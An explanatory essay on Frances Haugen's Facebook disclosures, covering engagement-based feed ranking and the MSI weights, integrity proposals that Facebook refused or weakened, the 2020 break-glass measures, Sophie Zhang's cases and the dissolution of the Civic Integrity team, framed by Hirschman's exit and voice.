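# Frances Haugen's Facebook disclosures and the limits of reforming a technology company from inside

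## Who Frances Haugen is and what reform from inside means

Frances Haugen is an American engineer and product manager who joined Facebook in 2019 to work on election misinformation. She left in May 2021 and gave regulators, legislators and journalists tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her team, Civic Integrity, dealt with elections and political harm. This was part of what Facebook calls integrity work, which means finding and reducing harm on its platforms, such as misinformation, hate speech and election interference. Facebook dissolved the team in December 2020, after the US presidential election, and Haugen decided while still employed there to take what she knew outside the company. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing reports based on her documents in September 2021. She gave her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October, then testified to a US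 Senate subcommittee on 5 October and a UK parliamentary committee on 25 October. She also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, disputed her account. Legislatures, regulators and courts were still dealing with the consequences of her disclosures in 2026.

### From ranking systems to Civic Integrity

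Haugen grew up in Iowa City, studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College and joined Google in 2006, straight after graduating. She later took an MBA at Harvard. She specialized in ranking, the software that decides the order in which people see search results or posts. She told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill in London that she had worked on search quality at Google and run the ranking of the home feed at Pinterest (transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). Between those two jobs she worked at Yelp. Facebook's feed ranking, which she later attacked, was the kind of system she had spent her career building, and she told the senators so.

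In her prepared Senate testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen says she took the Facebook job because someone close to her had become radicalised online. *Frances Haugen* (2022), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript of a talk in Cambridge, gives more detail. In 2014 complications of coeliac disease left her unable to walk, and an assistant she had hired helped her learn again. She came to think of him as a younger brother. After Bernie Sanders lost the Democratic nomination in 2016, the assistant drifted into conspiracy theories, and the friendship ended in thousand-word emails about whether George Soros ran the world economy. When a Facebook recruiter next wrote to her, she replied that she would only work on misinformation. The recruiter offered her a post in civic misinformation, which she accepted after hesitating for some time.

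Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*, reports that Haugen joined a team of 200 people. She had assumed the job was to prepare for the 2020 US election, but within two weeks she learned that her group covered the places where Facebook had no outside fact-checkers, which was most of the world. She later moved to counter-espionage. She never worked on Instagram or child safety, as a Facebook spokesman pointed out while she was testifying to senators. Her testimony about teenagers came from research reports that any employee could open.

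### How a feed ranked by engagement works

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, comment on or share them. When someone opens the app, the software gathers the posts it could show: those from friends, those from pages and groups the user follows, and others it recommends. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each post, the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total at the top. In simplified form:

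score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a reshare × chance of a reshare) + …

Meaningful social interactions (MSI), the measure Facebook introduced in 2018, is a score of this type. It adds up people's responses to a post without recording why they responded, so a comment insulting the author counts as much as one thanking them. A post that many people read but nobody answers scores low. In Cambridge, Haugen gave the example of a political party's paper on farm policy. European parties of left and right told Facebook's researchers that people used to read such posts, but that after the 2018 change they reached few people, while attacks on opponents spread.

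The effect is stronger in large groups. Haugen told the British committee that a group with half a million members might produce 500 to 1,000 posts a day, of which the feed delivers three. Choosing so few posts magnifies any slant in the score, so even a weak link between anger and comments will show far more strongly in the top three than in the group as a whole. Haugen also recalled that groups supplied about 60 per cent of what people saw in the News Feed, though she said she had no document for that figure.

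The system also serves the people who write the posts. Facebook's experiments had found that users who get more likes and reshares go on to post more, and Haugen says a shortage of new posts was a large part of the reason for the 2018 change. Without new posts, people close the app and see no advertisements.

Reducing harm can slow Facebook's growth. The company can try to remove harmful posts, which requires software that recognises them in every language its users speak, or it can slow the spread of all posts. For example, it could make users open a link before resharing it, or disable the share button once a post has passed through two people, so that the next person has to copy and paste it. Haugen favoured measures like these because they work in any language and don't require anyone to judge which ideas are bad. She said the limit on reshares would cut misinformation about as much as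 the whole fact-checking programme. But in some countries reshares made up 35 per cent of what people saw, and fewer reshares mean less to read, shorter visits and fewer advertisements sold.

Haugen told the British committee that Facebook did not want sessions to be 1 per cent shorter because that meant 1 per cent less revenue. The one-for-one rate is a rule of thumb, though a reasonable one for a company that depends on advertising. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the printed record of her October 2021 hearing, she goes further and says that Facebook chose profit any time safety threatened even 0.1 per cent of sessions. "Any time" cannot be literally right, because at the same hearing she described safeguards that Facebook switched on before the 2020 election, even though they reduced growth, and switched off afterwards.

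Zuckerberg rejected the whole argument in a post to staff. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies Before Parliament* quotes him calling it "deeply illogical" to say that Facebook deliberately pushed content that makes people angry for profit. Haugen had mostly avoided that charge. She told both legislatures that Facebook never set out to promote divisive material, but that it knew of this side effect and would not pay to reduce it.

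She also doubted that safety and profit conflict in the long run. Facebook keeps a comparison group of users who get no protection from its integrity systems, and those users spend less time on the site. A less toxic Facebook might therefore have more users in five or ten years, although she conceded that nobody could test this. If she is right, the obstacle for people inside the company is the short period over which it measures success. Someone who needs a proposal approved this quarter would still face much the same difficulty as if safety and profit did conflict in the long run.

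### Who decides at Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg founded the company and is its chief executive and chairman. Haugen told the Senate that he held over 55 per cent of the voting shares. With that majority he cannot lose a contested board election, so the directors who formally supervise him hold their seats with his consent. An employee who fails to persuade him cannot appeal to anyone higher in the company. In Connor's October 2026 interview, *Facebook whistleblower*, Haugen still bases her argument on his position rather than his character. She says that he is not evil, but that he works under historically unique conditions and will go on making bad decisions until society changes those conditions.

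In Haugen's account, metrics determined day-to-day decisions at Facebook. The company prided itself on having little hierarchy. Managers set a number for teams to raise and left them to work out how. Bonuses depended on meaningful social interactions (MSI), which made the measure hard to abandon even after research had tied it to harm.

Haugen's written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee describe how Facebook approved a change to its ranking. A product manager proposed the change, engineers tested it, and the results went to other teams, including Growth, which was responsible for expanding use, and Policy, which dealt with governments. Those teams had to agree before the change could launch, and they could recommend switching it off if it later hurt core measures such as the number or length of sessions. Integrity staff could therefore start a change, but they needed consent from colleagues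 responsible for other goals to launch it.

The teams did not always know what the others were doing. Haugen told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that one document treated frequent daily visits as a warning sign of addictive use, while in another, staff noticed that frequent visitors were more likely to stay on the platform and asked how to produce more of them. She said this happened because the company kept the people working on growth apart from those studying harm. People working on a later growth project could undo safety fixes that had taken months to win, without ever having heard of them.

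Public relations also influenced decisions. Facebook's research on a plan to hide like counts on Instagram found that it would do little good while comments remained visible. The staff who briefed Zuckerberg still recommended it, arguing that governments, journalists and academics wanted it. An integrity proposal could evidently succeed because it looked good to outsiders, an advantage that a more effective proposal lacked if nobody outside the company would notice it.

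A Facebook employee with a serious concern took it to a line manager, who decided whether to pass it on. Haugen said she repeatedly reported that critical teams were understaffed and was told that Facebook did remarkable things with few resources. She told the British committee that she had no number to call about a danger to the public, as a bus driver does. In Cambridge, she said that people who complained too much were sidelined.

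A questioner in Cambridge relayed a different account from a former Facebook director, who said that thoughtful people wrote critical reports all the time and that the company had not ignored them; the reports crossed many desks in a very busy place. Haugen thought he was sincere and that some reports had probably gone a little way up the company, but she objected that being too busy resulted from the company's own choices about hiring. The two accounts mostly agree. Facebook paid for the research and let staff across the company read it, which is more than many firms would do, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

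### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this situation come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what customers and members do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, arguing or organising, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, but Hirschman was interested in how the two affect each other.

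Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can help each other, because managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave and would be missed. They can also interfere with each other. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the most, had switched to lorries. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing them did not force it to improve.

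Voice therefore works best where leaving is possible but not too easy. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people hesitate before leaving, which gives them a reason to speak in the meantime. Loyalty can also be harmful, because someone who believes the organisation will do more damage without them can always find a reason to stay, and that reason looks stronger as things get worse. Hirschman also saw that people who care about what an organisation does to the public cannot fully leave it, since they still live with the results, so their real choice is whether to speak from inside or outside.

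Facebook's integrity staff fit this scheme fairly well. Haugen testified that the company struggled to recruit and keep enough people, so a threat to leave had some force, at least when many made it together. Yet experienced engineers in Silicon Valley could easily find other work, and each one who left over safety meant one fewer person arguing for it inside the company. Facebook also cultivated a kind of loyalty that may keep people from leaving but does little to encourage voice. Haugen wrote to the senators that from her first day of orientation she met a culture in which raising concerns risked alienating the "Facebook family" and being called a traitor.

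### Four things an employee can do

Voice and exit combine into four courses of action for an employee who thinks the company is doing harm.

- **Argue inside.** The employee does research, proposes changes and escalates to managers. This is the internal route. It gives access to the data and to the people who decide, and it works only as far as they are willing to be persuaded.
- **Leave quietly.** This costs the company a skilled worker and tells the public nothing. Managers may never learn the reason, and someone less troubled may take the job.
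- **Leave and criticise in public.** The critic can now speak to voters, legislators and future recruits, but has lost sight of current decisions, and the company can answer that the critic is mistaken or out of date.
- **Disclose documents.** The employee gives evidence to regulators, legislators or the press, before or after leaving. The legal and personal risk is greater, and so is the difficulty of denying what the company knew.

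Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Sophie Zhang, who worked on fake accounts and other inauthentic activity at Facebook, argued inside the company before she lost her job in 2020 and set out her allegations in an internal exit memo. The Whistleblowers Blog reports that she then testified publicly to the same British committee a week before Haugen did. Haugen had also argued inside the company, and she gathered documents while still employed but left before disclosing them.

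The documents made Haugen's claims harder for Facebook to dismiss. The company responded that her testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know", and its spokesman was right that she had not worked on child safety. Those replies might have been enough against a former employee's opinion, but they were weaker against research by Facebook's own staff. Because Facebook was publicly traded, Haugen could also complain to the SEC that it had misled investors, and claim the protection that US law gives to people who make such complaints. She told the British committee that she would not have had this option at a private company such as TikTok.

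### The question the case is used to answer

At the Senate hearing, Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Haugen whether she had concluded at a particular moment that "reform from the inside was impossible". She answered that it had been a long series of moments, and that the end of Civic Integrity finally convinced her. People now cite her case on the question of whether insiders can change a company when safety conflicts with its business.

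Whether reform from inside works depends largely on what counts as change. It is easier to persuade a company to make a minor fix than to give up growth, and easier to win a temporary safeguard than a new measure of success. The changes employees win are also an imperfect measure of their influence, because they may have prevented something worse, or won only what the company would have done anyway under pressure from the press. Judging their efforts therefore requires asking what would have happened without them, and neither Haugen's testimony nor Facebook's denials can establish that directly.

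In Cambridge, the journalist and historian John Naughton asked Haugen what she would tell a friend whose daughter had a new doctorate in machine learning and a job offer from Facebook. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, she replied that an ethical person could work there and that it was important for good people to do so, because the systems are so complicated that outsiders can hardly learn how they work. She advised living well below the salary to be free to follow one's conscience later.

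## 2016 to 2020: what Facebook's integrity staff changed and what they were refused

Facebook built most of its integrity teams after the 2016 US presidential election, when it faced criticism over false news and Russian interference on the site. Facebook (2021) counted 10,000 people working on safety and security in 2016. By February 2020 the number had passed 35,000, and about 40 teams contributed to election work, according to Facebook's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Elections* (2020).

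*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, who had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups. In 2017 the company placed integrity teams around its products and set up a task force called Common Ground to look for ways to reduce polarisation. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed the work.

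### How a proposal reached launch

Once a team had turned a research finding into a proposal and tested it, the proposal went to a launch review. Significant integrity changes went to a review that staff called "Eat Your Veggies", which included engineering managers and people from public policy, legal, marketing and public relations. If the departments could not agree, Zuckerberg decided. Lindsey Shepard, a product-marketing director who helped set up the review, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that engineers had perhaps overreacted to the 2016 election and that the meetings kept them in check.

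Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, proposed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users favoured. Integrity researchers had noticed that a small number of hyperactive, very partisan users produced a disproportionate share of bad behaviour. Some of these accounts were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Engagement-based ranking also gave someone who reacted to 1,500 posts far more influence over what others saw than someone who reacted to 15.

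Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected. People who heard him said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change, but cut its weighting by 80 per cent. According to people briefed on the meeting, he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year.

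The policy team's negative reviews ended work on another project, a system for classifying highly polarised content, and the launch review stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. One difficulty was that Facebook's researchers had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative pages more, and Republicans were already accusing the company of bias. Kaplan said he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process, and a company that decides what billions of people see does need someone to ask about side effects. Uribe replied that executives looked only at American politics, and that proposals like his had the opposite effect in other countries.

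The integrity teams also won partial victories. Facebook began to favour news stories that appealed to a broad range of users, and it penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent readers to pages full of advertisements. Common Ground, whose staff had described some of their own ideas as "antigrowth", achieved less. In September 2018 managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving from the good of society to value for the individual user. Cox left some months later, and Common Ground disbanded.

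### The 2018 formula

During these arguments, Facebook rebuilt the News Feed around meaningful social interactions (MSI). Zuckerberg presented the change in January 2018 as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal memos gave a second reason, a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights for the first half of 2018. Put as a formula, they were:

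MSI points = closeness × (1 × likes + 5 × emoji reactions + 5 × reshares without text + 15 × event replies + 30 × significant comments, messages and reshares)

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. The closeness multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same values except for an event reply, which it lists at 30 points.

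With these weights, a post with 100 likes and no other responses earned 100 points before the multiplier. A post with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and five hostile one-sentence comments earned 220 (20 + 50 + 150), more than twice as many points from about a third as many responses.

Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and drew on experiments in which it gave people extra likes and comments. Survey respondents cared more about who gave the feedback than what form it took, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. As Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz, the company does not seem to have asked what people thought of the content of the posts or comments.

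The change to MSI met the needs of the business by slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. Where daily use did not increase, the company adjusted the change quickly. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video.

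### What researchers found in political content

Complaints about the effect on public debate began the same year. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading while its other work struggled. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it depended on Facebook for traffic, so Facebook's own research is better evidence. In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were negative, and then found the same pattern at 13 other publishers.

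The best-known evidence is an internal report from April 2019 on complaints by European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. The parties were describing their own conduct and had a motive to blame an algorithm, but they were also admitting to something unflattering, and their accounts fit the pattern in the comments data. This evidence does not show how much the 2018 change altered politics as a whole. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but does not address the researchers' narrower claim.

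Data scientists identified reshares as a large part of the problem. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

### Three years to correct one reaction

The best-documented correction is the change to the weight of the angry reaction, which Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstruct in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* from the documents Haugen disclosed. In 2017 Facebook made each of its five new emoji reactions worth five likes, partly to encourage people to use them. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* later criticised the Washington Post's headline for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger, which is a fair objection because "love" had the same weight. The harm came from weighting the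 reactions equally when people used some of them much more often on bad posts.

In 2018 Facebook lowered the value of every reaction to four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine material. That April the company added a way to demote posts that drew an unusual amount of anger, although it is unclear from the documents where this applied. In July staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to one like or zero. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because the company preferred not to distinguish between emotions. Staff proposed the change again later that year, without success.

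Facebook changed its decision in 2020, after further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. It first cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes. In September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

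The small downside should not have been very surprising, since a 2020 document put angry reactions at 429 million a week and likes at 63 billion. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have contributed only about 3 per cent as many points as likes did. Facebook had moved 11 countries away from pure MSI within months of seeing a loss of users, but it took more than a year to act on the 2019 research about anger. Public relations also influenced the weight it chose. According to Metz, staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

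Some of the demotions that integrity staff fought for and won made no difference to the posts that spread most widely. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. Facebook's standard penalty could halve a suspect post's score, but half a billion was still enough to put it at the top of a feed.

### The change for civic and health posts

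The ranking software also moved a post up if it predicted that, once the user shared it, people further down the chain of reshares would comment or share it again. Facebook called this "downstream MSI". Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries at risk of violence, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, dates the start of the work earlier. He says in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) that the company began phasing out these predictions for political and social posts in late 2019 and never restored them.

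Integrity staff wanted to apply the change to everything else. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, took the proposal to Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that he did not think they "could go broad". She reported that he was willing to test it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Stepanov's memo contains the clearest statement of a rule in the documents on ranking. Zuckerberg did not dispute the finding or say that the change would harm free speech. Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo directly, and Stepanov had little reason to distort what Zuckerberg had said, because the memo was for colleagues who needed to know what to do next. The rule also explains why civic and health posts were the place to start, since MSI would fall less if the change covered two topics than if it covered the whole feed.

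### Break-glass measures

For the 2020 election, Facebook prepared temporary controls that it called break-glass measures. The Wire traces them to the company's experience in several countries, including Brazil and the United States. Some measures reduced the spread of posts that software rated as likely to incite violence. Others let the software delete suspect posts at a lower level of confidence, before anyone had reviewed them. Others limited live video about the election. Facebook also tried to stop recommending political groups, and it limited each group member to inviting 100 people a day, later 30.

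*Internal Alarm, Public Shrugs* (Mac and Frenkel, 2021) reproduces a note in which a data scientist counted about 15 measures before the election and another 15 in the days after it. He guessed that they had at least halved the rule-breaking content that people saw. He also recorded resentment among Republican users and "collateral damage", meaning that Facebook had removed or demoted posts that broke no rules. In the days after the election, about 10 per cent of views of political content in the United States were of posts alleging fraud.

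The measures did not stop the movement that disputed the result. Facebook banned the first Stop the Steal group on 5 November, when it had over 360,000 members, and supporters moved to other groups. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that 0.3 per cent of the members of such groups sent 30 per cent of the invitations. Facebook's researchers had warned about mass inviters in August. They later concluded that even with the tighter cap, the groups "were regardless able to grow substantially".

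Facebook began relaxing the measures in November. An internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) lists as many as 22 that Facebook withdrew after the election. Many integrity staff had lobbied to keep the measures longer, and some wanted to make a few permanent. Rosen says the company withdrew certain measures gradually as warning signs such as user reports returned to earlier levels, and kept many others until the inauguration. Three former employees told Mac and Frenkel that the company acted because executives expected complaints about measures such as the limits on fringe right-wing pages. Both reasons could have played a part.

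On 6 January 2021, as a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook staff hurried to restore measures the company had switched off. One of them stopped groups from renaming themselves with terms such as Stop the Steal. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* lists it among the restrictions that Facebook had used in 2020 and then withdrawn. Mac and Frenkel report that technical faults prevented staff from fully applying it that day. Facebook also cut the maximum weight of a live video from 600 to 60. Haugen cited this change in her evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill to argue that the measures had little to do with censorship, since a lower weight applies to every live video whatever its politics. Her argument holds for live video but not for the automatic deletion of suspect posts.

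Nobody can show that keeping the measures would have prevented the attack. The groups grew while many of the measures were in force, and Rosen is right that the people who broke into the building were responsible for doing so. The withdrawal does show how Facebook treated controls that its own staff thought useful in normal times. The main example is the limit on "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is not a friend or follower of the person who first posted them. In April 2019 a data scientist estimated that controls on deep reshares would cut political misinformation in links by 25 per cent and in photos by half. Facebook was willing to use such limits briefly but not permanently. Stone said this was because they reduced harmless posts as much as harmful ones.

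One restriction did last. In October 2021 Stone said that Facebook was still not recommending political groups.

### Haugen's work on misinformation

Haugen joined Facebook in June 2019 to work on misinformation that fact-checkers did not reach. In a 2023 radio interview, WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, she said she realised within a couple of months that she could not do the job. Facebook counted a post as false only if an outside fact-checker had rated it false. Her team was responsible for everything else, so it could not prove that it had reduced any misinformation. Her assigned mentor told her that for this reason the team should not exist.

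Facebook judged teams by how much they improved its metrics, but it had no accepted measure of success for Haugen's work. This was a serious disadvantage, and her work could fail without any executive rejecting it.

An early project concerned Myanmar, where United Nations investigators had criticised Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya minority. The company had promised human rights groups an inbox where they could reach a specialist within 24 hours. When Haugen's team tried to improve the inbox, they found that Facebook had never maintained it and that updating it would take six months. She called this her first shock about how the company allocated resources. She told the British committee that she had repeatedly warned managers about understaffing, without result. Colleagues told her that hiring was difficult, but she did not accept that explanation from a company with such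 large profits.

Haugen told the committee that she had founded a project that sorted Facebook's users into communities by the pages and groups they used, so that staff could see which communities received the most harmful content. Other teams later used it to study Covid misinformation and found that 4 per cent of the communities received 80 per cent of it. They could use this research infrastructure without any change to ranking. The people who had made the earlier decisions still decided what to do about the problems it revealed.

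### Sophie Zhang and the fake pages

Fake likes and comments break Facebook's rules, so Sophie Zhang, a data scientist on the team that dealt with them, did not need to persuade anyone to adopt a new principle. Between 2018 and 2020 she found political manipulation in about 25 countries. In Honduras, someone who ran the president's official page also controlled hundreds of Facebook Pages, which are profiles intended for businesses and organisations. These Pages had human names and photographs and looked like ordinary supporters. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used thousands of such Pages to harass the opposition.

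Facebook had a team for fake accounts but none for fake Pages, so Zhang had to find someone willing to take responsibility. The company ranked problems by volume, and a campaign in a small country was tiny compared with commercial spam. Managers also took a lack of press coverage to mean that a problem was unimportant. Facebook took most of a year to act in Honduras. It eventually banned the Azerbaijani network, which returned within months. When Zhang gave evidence in London, the MP Dean Russell asked whether legal liability might have made Facebook respond overnight instead of after ten months. She said "Potentially", depending on how the company was liable and how the rules were enforced.

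Zhang blamed haste and disorder more than malice. She had also acted against many networks on her own authority, so a junior employee was deciding which countries' politics would receive attention. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020. She refused a $64,000 severance payment that would have restricted what she could say, and on her last day posted a 7,800-word memo on the internal message board. Facebook took it down, but Popovich (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Testifies Before Parliament*, notes that BuzzFeed News reported on it that month.

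### What departing employees wrote

Zhang's memo was the longest of several farewell notes that integrity staff wrote to colleagues explaining themselves. Another was by the researcher who created "Carol Smith", an imaginary conservative mother in North Carolina, in the summer of 2019. Carol followed mainstream conservative pages, and within a week Facebook was recommending material about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of paedophiles in government. The researcher left in August 2020. In her exit note, which Mac and Frenkel quote, she wrote that Facebook was "knowingly exposing users to risks of integrity harms" and had known about the problem for over a year.

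Facebook restricted QAnon the month she left. Stone said her study helped inform the later decision to remove it. If so, her work succeeded, but only after the movement had gained a national following and its supporters had run for Congress. She cited the delay as a reason for leaving.

Others gave their reasons outside the company. Uribe told reporters he left because he was frustrated with executives. *Here's How to Fix Facebook, According to Former Employees and Leading Critics* (Perrigo, 2021) reports that Yaël Eisenstat, who ran election integrity for political advertising, left after senior leaders rejected a tool to scan political advertisements for misinformation. People who had won their arguments had less reason to write farewell posts, so the posts probably make reform from inside look less successful than it was, though they are better evidence of what wore people down. Haugen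 described colleagues who stayed because one person trying seemed better than none, and who burned out.

### Facebook's figures on safety

Facebook answered charges of neglect mainly by pointing to the scale of its effort. *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reports that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that the company had spent more than $13 billion in this area since 2016. It also says that Facebook had placed safety specialists inside product teams and required new products to pass an integrity review. Zuckerberg asked why Facebook would employ more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field if it did not care about the problem.

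These sums are large, but less so relative to Facebook's revenue. Spread over about five years, $13 billion is $2.6 billion a year, or 3 per cent of Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion. Haugen overstated the spending when she spoke of $14 billion "a year" to the British committee. She argued that the right amount might be $25 billion or more, but gave no calculation to support that figure.

The totals are compatible with her complaint, because a company can employ 40,000 people on safety and still leave the Myanmar inbox without a maintainer. A larger budget also would not have changed most of the refusals described above, since changing the weight of a reaction, for example, takes very few engineers.

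### Did cost to growth decide the outcome?

The table shows the main decisions on ranking and distribution. Most of the drawbacks it lists are ones people expected at the time, because Facebook published few measurements of them.

| Proposal | Outcome | Likely cost to growth | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing Sharing, 2017 | Launched at a fifth of its strength | Unclear | Unfair to publishers with keen followers |
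| Lower weight for angry reactions, 2019 | Refused | Small | Reluctance to distinguish between emotions |
| No weight for angry reactions, 2020 | Launched | None found | Users disliked receiving them |
| No downstream MSI for civic and health posts, 2020 | Launched | Limited to two topics | Less false content in tests |
| The same change for other posts, 2020 | Refused if it materially reduced MSI | Larger | Loss of MSI |
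| Permanent limit on deep reshares | Refused | Large in some countries | Reduced harmless posts too |
| Most other break-glass measures, 2020 | Temporary | Some | Too blunt for normal use |
| No recommendations of political groups | Kept after the election | Some | Risk from political groups |

In its largest refusals, Facebook mostly turned down changes that were likely to hurt growth. Integrity staff won no permanent change to the ranking of all posts that is known to have reduced engagement, and in the one case where Zuckerberg's reasoning is documented, he judged the proposal by its effect on engagement. The best counterexample is Facebook's decision to keep recommendations of political groups turned off, even though groups were an important source of growth. However, turning them back on would have been hard to defend after the Capitol attack.

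A proposal that required little sacrifice from Facebook could still fail, as the 2019 proposal on angry reactions did. Kaplan's department stopped projects because of their effect on publishers and on the company's relations with conservatives, and Zhang's cases stalled because no team was responsible for them. Someone proposing a change therefore had to show that it required little sacrifice, that it would not cause political trouble and that somebody was responsible for carrying it out. The proposals that reached Zuckerberg may also have been the more modest ones, since staff who knew his views had little reason to spend months on an idea he would reject.

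The changes that succeeded depended on people inside the company. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. People outside the company could not object to that weight because they did not know about it until the documents came out.

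## December 2020 to May 2021: the end of the Civic Integrity team and the decision to disclose

In early December 2020 Facebook told the roughly 300 people in Civic Integrity that it was splitting up their team. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, which draws on internal memos, reports that they would join teams in Central Integrity, a bigger organisation under Guy Rosen. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, was on leave and seemed likely to look for another role when he returned.

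Facebook kept the staff and reassigned their work, but it no longer had a single team, with its own head, responsible for elections and political harm. According to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*, the team's leader had asked its members to take an oath to put the public good before Facebook's private interest. After the reorganisation, the members reported to other managers, and Haugen spent months trying to re-establish her credibility in a different part of the company.

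### How Facebook justified the change

Facebook denies that it dissolved the team. In a CNN interview excerpted by Media Matters, Monika Bickert, its vice-president for content policy, said that Civic Integrity had become part of a bigger team. The company told TIME that it had spread the members out to increase their influence. That explanation has some merit, because integrity staff had often needed other teams' consent to launch a change, and specialists spread across the company might have won that consent more easily. But they might also have found it harder to argue an unpopular case without a leader whose only job was to back them.

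Former employees gave a less flattering reason for the team's end, saying in reporting quoted by Nieman Lab that management had grown tired of its criticisms. According to the same reporting, many election staff were so exhausted that they took leave or moved to other jobs. The team would probably have lost people anyway.

The timing is harder to defend, because Facebook dispersed its election specialists while the campaign to overturn the result was gathering strength, and after it had started withdrawing its break-glass measures. Rosen says the company designed its election strategy to last through the inauguration. Facebook's election war room did stay open until then, as Fortune (2021) reports, but the company had already split up the team with the most experience of the problem.

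Haugen told senators that the decision felt like a "betrayal of the promises" Facebook had made to its election staff, who had sacrificed a great deal for the work, BNN Bloomberg reports. In *Whistleblower*, CBS News' transcript of her *60 Minutes* interview, she paraphrases managers as saying that the election had passed without riots and Civic Integrity could now be disbanded. She said that was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough to keep the platform from being dangerous.

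### Her argument for going outside

Haugen took seriously her colleagues' reasons for staying, which she described in a public conversation with Jeff Horwitz, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who received her documents (Hendrix, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*). Integrity staff knew of dangers that might kill people, such as Facebook increasing hostility to Muslims in India. They also knew they were too few, and that if anyone left there would be "one less good person working on this".

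Haugen told CBS News that person after person had tackled the problem inside Facebook and "ground themselves to the ground". By staying, they kept the work going but also let the company carry on with too few staff. When they wore out, their successors faced the same choice of whether to stay, with no more resources.

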